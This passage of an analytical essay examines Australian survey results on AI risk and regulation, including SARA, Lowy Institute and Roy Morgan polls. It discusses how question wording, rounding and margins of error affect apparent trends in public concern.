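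In one version of a public survey run alongside the forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5%. In another version, which gave people examples of unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage, it was 1 in 15 million. On the arithmetic used above, odds of 1 in 15 million by 2100 mean about seven expected deaths a year, so the same public could rate the risk from extinction as far higher or far lower than the risk from flying, depending on the format.

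The 2025 trade-off questions avoid part of this problem because they state the probabilities, so respondents only had to say whether they would accept a given risk from AI, not estimate it. The questions also make the trade-offs clearer by stating the downside of caution, either years of waiting or the loss of large benefits. The length of the delay seems to have mattered, since Noetel reports 80% support for a ten-year delay but only "majority" support for a fifty-year one.

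But the questions still use percentages from the range that the researcher thought people judge badly. Someone may read "from 5% to 0.5%" as "from risky to much safer", and would have given the same answer to a cut from 5% to 2%. Giving randomly chosen groups different numbers would test this. If support hardly changed, the 80% would show that people prefer safety to speed, but not how large a cut in risk they would wait ten years for.

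The delay question also assumes that waiting would cut risk tenfold, which is a lot to expect. In the Delphi study, experts thought that practical, cost-effective safety measures would reduce the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities only from 21.5% to about 12%. Delay is a different policy and might achieve more, but only if researchers used the time well and other countries waited too. As Noetel paraphrases it, the question also doesn't state the downsides of delay, such as medical treatments arriving ten years late, so respondents have to think of them themselves.

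The 1% question is the toughest test of caution because it spells out the benefits. For a woman who expects to live another 40 years and cares only about the length of her own life, 20 extra years would justify any risk of catastrophe up to one in three, even if the catastrophe would kill her at once. Half of respondents refused the gamble at 1%. They may have cared about humanity's future, objected to gambling with other people's lives, or doubted that AI would deliver the benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines a similar trade-off at the level of government, namely how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should tolerate for faster economic growth.

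The other half of respondents either accepted the 1% risk or did not clearly refuse it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample (94 + 50 − 100) expected AI to be as safe as aviation but did not reject a 1% chance of catastrophe. Yet if a catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity, matching aviation's 150 deaths a year would require keeping the chance of one by 2100 to about 1 in 71,000.

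The delay that 80% supported would also fall short of that standard, because it leaves a 0.5% risk, which on the same assumptions is about 360 times aviation's toll. Supporters did not necessarily find 0.5% acceptable, since the alternative offered was 5%. But a regulator who took the 94% literally would have to reject the outcome most respondents preferred and demand proof of a level of safety that no current forecasting method could establish.

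## What has changed since 2024, and do other surveys agree?

Two other polls that repeated their questions show that Australians have become more worried about AI since SARA's first wave in early 2024. Noetel's article on SARA 2025 gives no 2024 figures for comparison, and none of its results matches a headline question from the earlier wave.

### The 2024 baseline

Respondents to SARA 2024 disagreed about AI itself. About four in ten supported its development and three in ten opposed it. Four in ten expected it to do more good than harm, and another four in ten expected the opposite. They agreed much more about what the government should do. Noetel and colleagues report that 86% wanted a new body to regulate AI, similar to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines. Two-thirds would have supported a six-month pause in AI development so that regulators could catch up.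 A member of the team argued that people can consistently like a technology and want it strictly controlled, pointing out that Australians support both buying nuclear submarines and banning nuclear weapons.

About a third of respondents thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. AI ranked third among possible causes, behind nuclear war and climate change but ahead of a pandemic or an asteroid. Eight in ten agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, so at least 47% of the sample (80 − 33) supported the priority without thinking such an extinction moderately likely. That is a reasonable position, since people also insure houses they don't expect to burn down. But the statement was easy to agree with, because agreeing didn't require giving up another priority.

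Another question did force some choices, by asking people to pick the three most important things for the government to do about AI. Preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" came first. At least one in four people also chose each of these:

- safety audits before a model's release
- making companies liable for harm
- preventing human extinction
- reducing job losses
- making sure people know when AI has produced something.

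All the options concerned AI, so the answers don't show whether people would put any of them ahead of hospitals or housing.

The survey also asked how concerned people were about 14 possible harms. People worried most that AI would act in ways that were unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. Job losses, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and failures in critical infrastructure also ranked high. AI-assisted surveillance and bias and discrimination in AI decisions worried people least. This order may partly reflect how broad each item was. Someone annoyed by a chatbot's mistakes and someone afraid of a machine takeover could both be very concerned about "untrustworthy" AI, whereas biased decisions are a much narrower problem.

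### Similar subjects, different questions

Several results from the two waves cover similar ground, which makes it tempting to read them as trends.

| Subject | SARA 2024 | SARA 2025 | Difference between the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government body for AI | 86% wanted a new regulator | 90% would trust AI more with an AISI | Support for a regulator; trust gained from an institute |
| Slowing AI down | Two-thirds backed a six-month pause | 80% backed a ten-year delay | The 2025 question promised a tenfold cut in catastrophic risk |
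| The government's priorities | Preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes ranked first | 72% put managing risks before driving innovation | A choice of three from a list; a choice between two aims |
| Privacy | Surveillance was among the least feared harms | Privacy was the leading barrier to using AI, at 57% | Fear of a harm; reasons not to use a product |

Support for slowing AI was 13 points higher in 2025 than in 2024 (second row), even though the proposed delay was twenty times longer. That difference is too large to be sampling chance, but changes in the question can explain it, so it isn't good evidence of a trend. In 2024 people heard that a pause would give regulators time, and in 2025 they heard that a delay would make catastrophe ten times less likely.

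The two answers in the last row are compatible, although they look like a reversal. A person who is relaxed about AI in security cameras may still refuse to type their bank details into a chatbot.

Other 2025 results have no counterpart among the 2024 headline findings. These include the aviation comparison, trust in technology companies, the forced choice between too much and too little regulation, and the questions about accepting a 1% risk or a long delay. SARA 2025 is the baseline for later waves on these subjects.

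Rounded figures are also too coarse to measure change. Noetel and colleagues wrote that nine in ten Australians wanted the country to play a leading role in international AI regulation, but elsewhere they put support for Australian leadership at eight in ten. A result near 85% could have been rounded to either figure. If the two figures had come from different waves, they would have looked like a ten-point change.

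### When is a change more than chance?

If both waves asked an identical question and the exact percentages are known, a change is statistically significant when it exceeds its margin of error, which combines the margins of the two waves. Suppose agreement with a statement fell from 40% of the 1,141 people in 2024 to 36% of the 933 people in 2025. The margin of error for that change is 4.2 points, so chance alone could explain the fall. The margin is about 4.3 points for percentages near 50% and about 2.6 points for those near 90%. Weighting increases these margins. If it cut each wave's effective sample by 30%, as it did in the Australia Institute's poll, the 4.3 points would become 5.2.

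Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. If opinion had not changed, each comparison would have a 5% chance of a false alarm. Comparing all 14 harms across two waves would then give a 51% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁴), assuming the answers vary independently. In practice, people who fear one harm tend to fear others, which changes the figure. A five-point rise in concern about a single harm would therefore be weak evidence of a change in opinion, while a similar rise for most of the harms would be more convincing.

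A change between surveys may be too large to be chance and still not reflect a change of opinion. If the 2025 sample came from a panel whose members trusted technology less, measured concern would rise even if nobody had changed their mind. Changes in weighting can have the same effect. In Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems* (2023), 903 of 1,481 respondents (61%) thought AI created more problems than it solved, but weighting reduced this to 57%, so weighting one wave and not the next could produce an apparent four-point change.

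### Two polls that repeated their questions

The strongest evidence of a trend comes from the Lowy Institute (2026), a foreign policy think tank, which surveyed 2,013 adults from the randomly recruited Life in Australia panel between 2 and 15 March 2026. The question in its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asks people whether, "on balance", AI's risks or its benefits are greater for society. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports a later result from the same pollster.

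Roy Morgan surveyed people by text message in August 2023 and again in October 2025, when 3,543 people responded. It published the 2025 results in *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025).

| Pollster | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowy Institute | Risks of AI outweigh the benefits | 52% (2024) | 64% (March 2026), 65% (reported November 2026) |
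| Lowy Institute | Benefits of AI outweigh the risks | 45% (2024) | 34% (March 2026) |
| Roy Morgan | AI creates more problems than it solves | 57% (August 2023) | 65% (October 2025) |
| Roy Morgan | AI presents a risk of human extinction within two decades | 20% (August 2023) | 25% (October 2025) |

The Lowy Institute reports a simple margin of error of 2.2 points for its March poll and a design effect of 1.13, so its 2,013 respondents give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 1,780. If the 2024 sample was about the same size, the margin of error for a change between the polls is 3.3 points, and the 12-point rise is nearly four times that. The further one-point rise by November is well within the margin, so opinion seems to have become more negative between the 2024 poll and March 2026 and then held steady. SARA 2025 took place during the period of the rise.

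Although Lowy's panel was recruited at random, the people who agree to take part may well differ from everyone else. Only 6.5% of those approached joined the panel, and after allowing for those who later left or didn't answer this poll, the response rate was 2.6%. But if participants differ from everyone else in the same way each time, the bias largely cancels out when we subtract one result from another, so a repeated poll can measure a change in opinion better than the level of opinion at one time.

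Roy Morgan's changes also exceed their margins of error, which are about 3.0 points for the problems question and 2.5 for the extinction question. The company gave half the sample the statement that AI creates more problems than it solves and the other half the opposite statement, which roughly cancels out the effect of people who tend to agree with any statement they are given.

The two Roy Morgan surveys were not identical, however. The 2023 sample included people aged 16 and 17, who make up only about 3% of the population surveyed. Even if all of them had taken the optimistic side, leaving them out would have raised the 57% to no more than 59%. A more serious difference is that in 2025 people answered two extra questions about AI's effects on them personally before the one on extinction, which may have influenced their answers to it. Roy Morgan's partner in the 2023 survey was the Campaign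 for AI Safety, which wants a ban on developing dangerous AI, but Roy Morgan kept the wording of the main questions in 2025.

Younger people account for much of the change. In 2023, 51% of people under 35 thought AI created more problems than it solved, compared with about 65% of those over 50. By 2025, no age group was below 62%. The Lowy Institute also found its trend across age, education and income groups. Roy Morgan's results for small states are much less reliable. Belief in a risk of extinction fell from 37% to 15% in Tasmania while it rose nationally. But Tasmania has about 2% of the population, so the 2023 figure probably came from around 30 people.

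SARA's 2024 result fits the start of this trend. Its respondents split evenly between expecting good and expecting harm, with a fifth taking neither side. Allowing for that fifth, the result resembles the Lowy Institute's 45% to 52% split in the same year. If SARA had repeated the question in late 2025, it would probably have found more pessimism, but we can't infer how much more from a poll with different wording.

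Combining results from different pollsters can produce a trend that never happened. Hendy (2025), in *Aussies more scared than excited about AI*, reports that 30% of Australians thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Placed between the Lowy Institute's 45% in 2024 and 34% in 2026, that figure would suggest a sharp fall and then a partial recovery. Similarly, *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* reports that only 46% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. It was published the month before the Lowy Institute's poll found 64%. A middle option may explain that gap, since 98% of the Lowy Institute's respondents chose one side or the other.

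### Trust and regulation in other surveys

Hendy's figure comes from a study that Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey of Melbourne Business School led with the consulting firm KPMG. They surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use* reports that half of Australians used AI regularly, but only 36% were willing to trust it and 78% were concerned about negative outcomes.

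That 36% is higher than the 23% in SARA 2025 who trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe, but the two results don't conflict, because the first is about the technology and the second is about the companies behind it. Lagonsin covers a third subject, how people will use AI, and reports that 44% in the Tech Policy Design Institute's 2026 survey had little or no trust that it would be used responsibly, while 1% had complete trust.

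The Melbourne and KPMG study supports SARA's findings on regulation more directly. It found that 77% of Australians thought regulation was necessary and only 30% thought current laws and safeguards were adequate. Similarly, 86% of respondents in SARA 2024 wanted a regulator, and 83% in SARA 2025 thought regulation lagged behind the technology.

The study also gives two reasons not to read too much into those majorities. Of its Australian respondents, 80% expected oversight by the government and *existing* regulators, and 77% favoured regulation shared with industry. Many SARA respondents who said they wanted a new body might therefore have accepted a stronger version of the present system. And 90% of the study's Australian respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI. When people who know so little about the rules call them inadequate or slow, they are expressing unease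 about AI more than a judgement of Australian law.

### Which dangers people name

In November 2024 and July 2025, the Australian National University's National Security College asked more than 12,000 people to rate 15 possible threats over the next decade. According to Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025), the use of AI to attack Australian people and businesses was among the five most serious in July. About three in four rated it a "major" or "moderate" threat. This agrees with SARA 2024, where cyber attacks and autonomous weapons were among the leading fears, although including "moderate" answers raises the total.

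Several surveys also find fear of job losses. In a 2026 Pew Research Center study cited by Xinhua, 76% of Australians expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Pew covered more than 30 countries, and Australians were among the most likely to feel more concerned than excited about AI.

People describe different worries when nobody gives them a list. Roy Morgan asked respondents in 2025 to explain in their own words why AI created more problems than it solved. The most common reasons were:

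- loss of critical thinking and creativity (20%)
- inaccurate answers (19%)
- environmental damage (18%)
- misinformation and deepfakes (17%)
- job losses (14%).

Catastrophe did not make the top five, though it was the leading priority for government in SARA 2024. This is partly because the questions were different. A person can complain about a chatbot's wrong answers and still want the government to concentrate on the worst dangers. But the result also suggests that catastrophic risk is not the first thing most Australians associate with AI, even though they rate it as serious when asked about it.

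The wording of a question can change how many people say they expect AI to cause extinction. About a third of SARA's respondents in 2024 thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, while Roy Morgan found that 20% in 2023 and 25% in 2025 saw a risk of it within 20 years. The longer period should raise SARA's figure, since anyone who expects extinction within 20 years must also expect it within 50. But Roy Morgan's wording should raise its own figure, since a person who puts the chance at 1% could agree that there is "a risk" without thinking extinction "moderately likely". In 2025, 75% still said no to Roy Morgan's question, which suggests that most people took "a risk" to mean a serious one.

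The answer options probably matter too. Roy Morgan's respondents had to answer yes or no, while SARA's could choose among degrees of likelihood. People with no firm view often choose something near the middle of a scale, so some of the third of SARA's respondents may have been unsure about extinction rather than worried about it.
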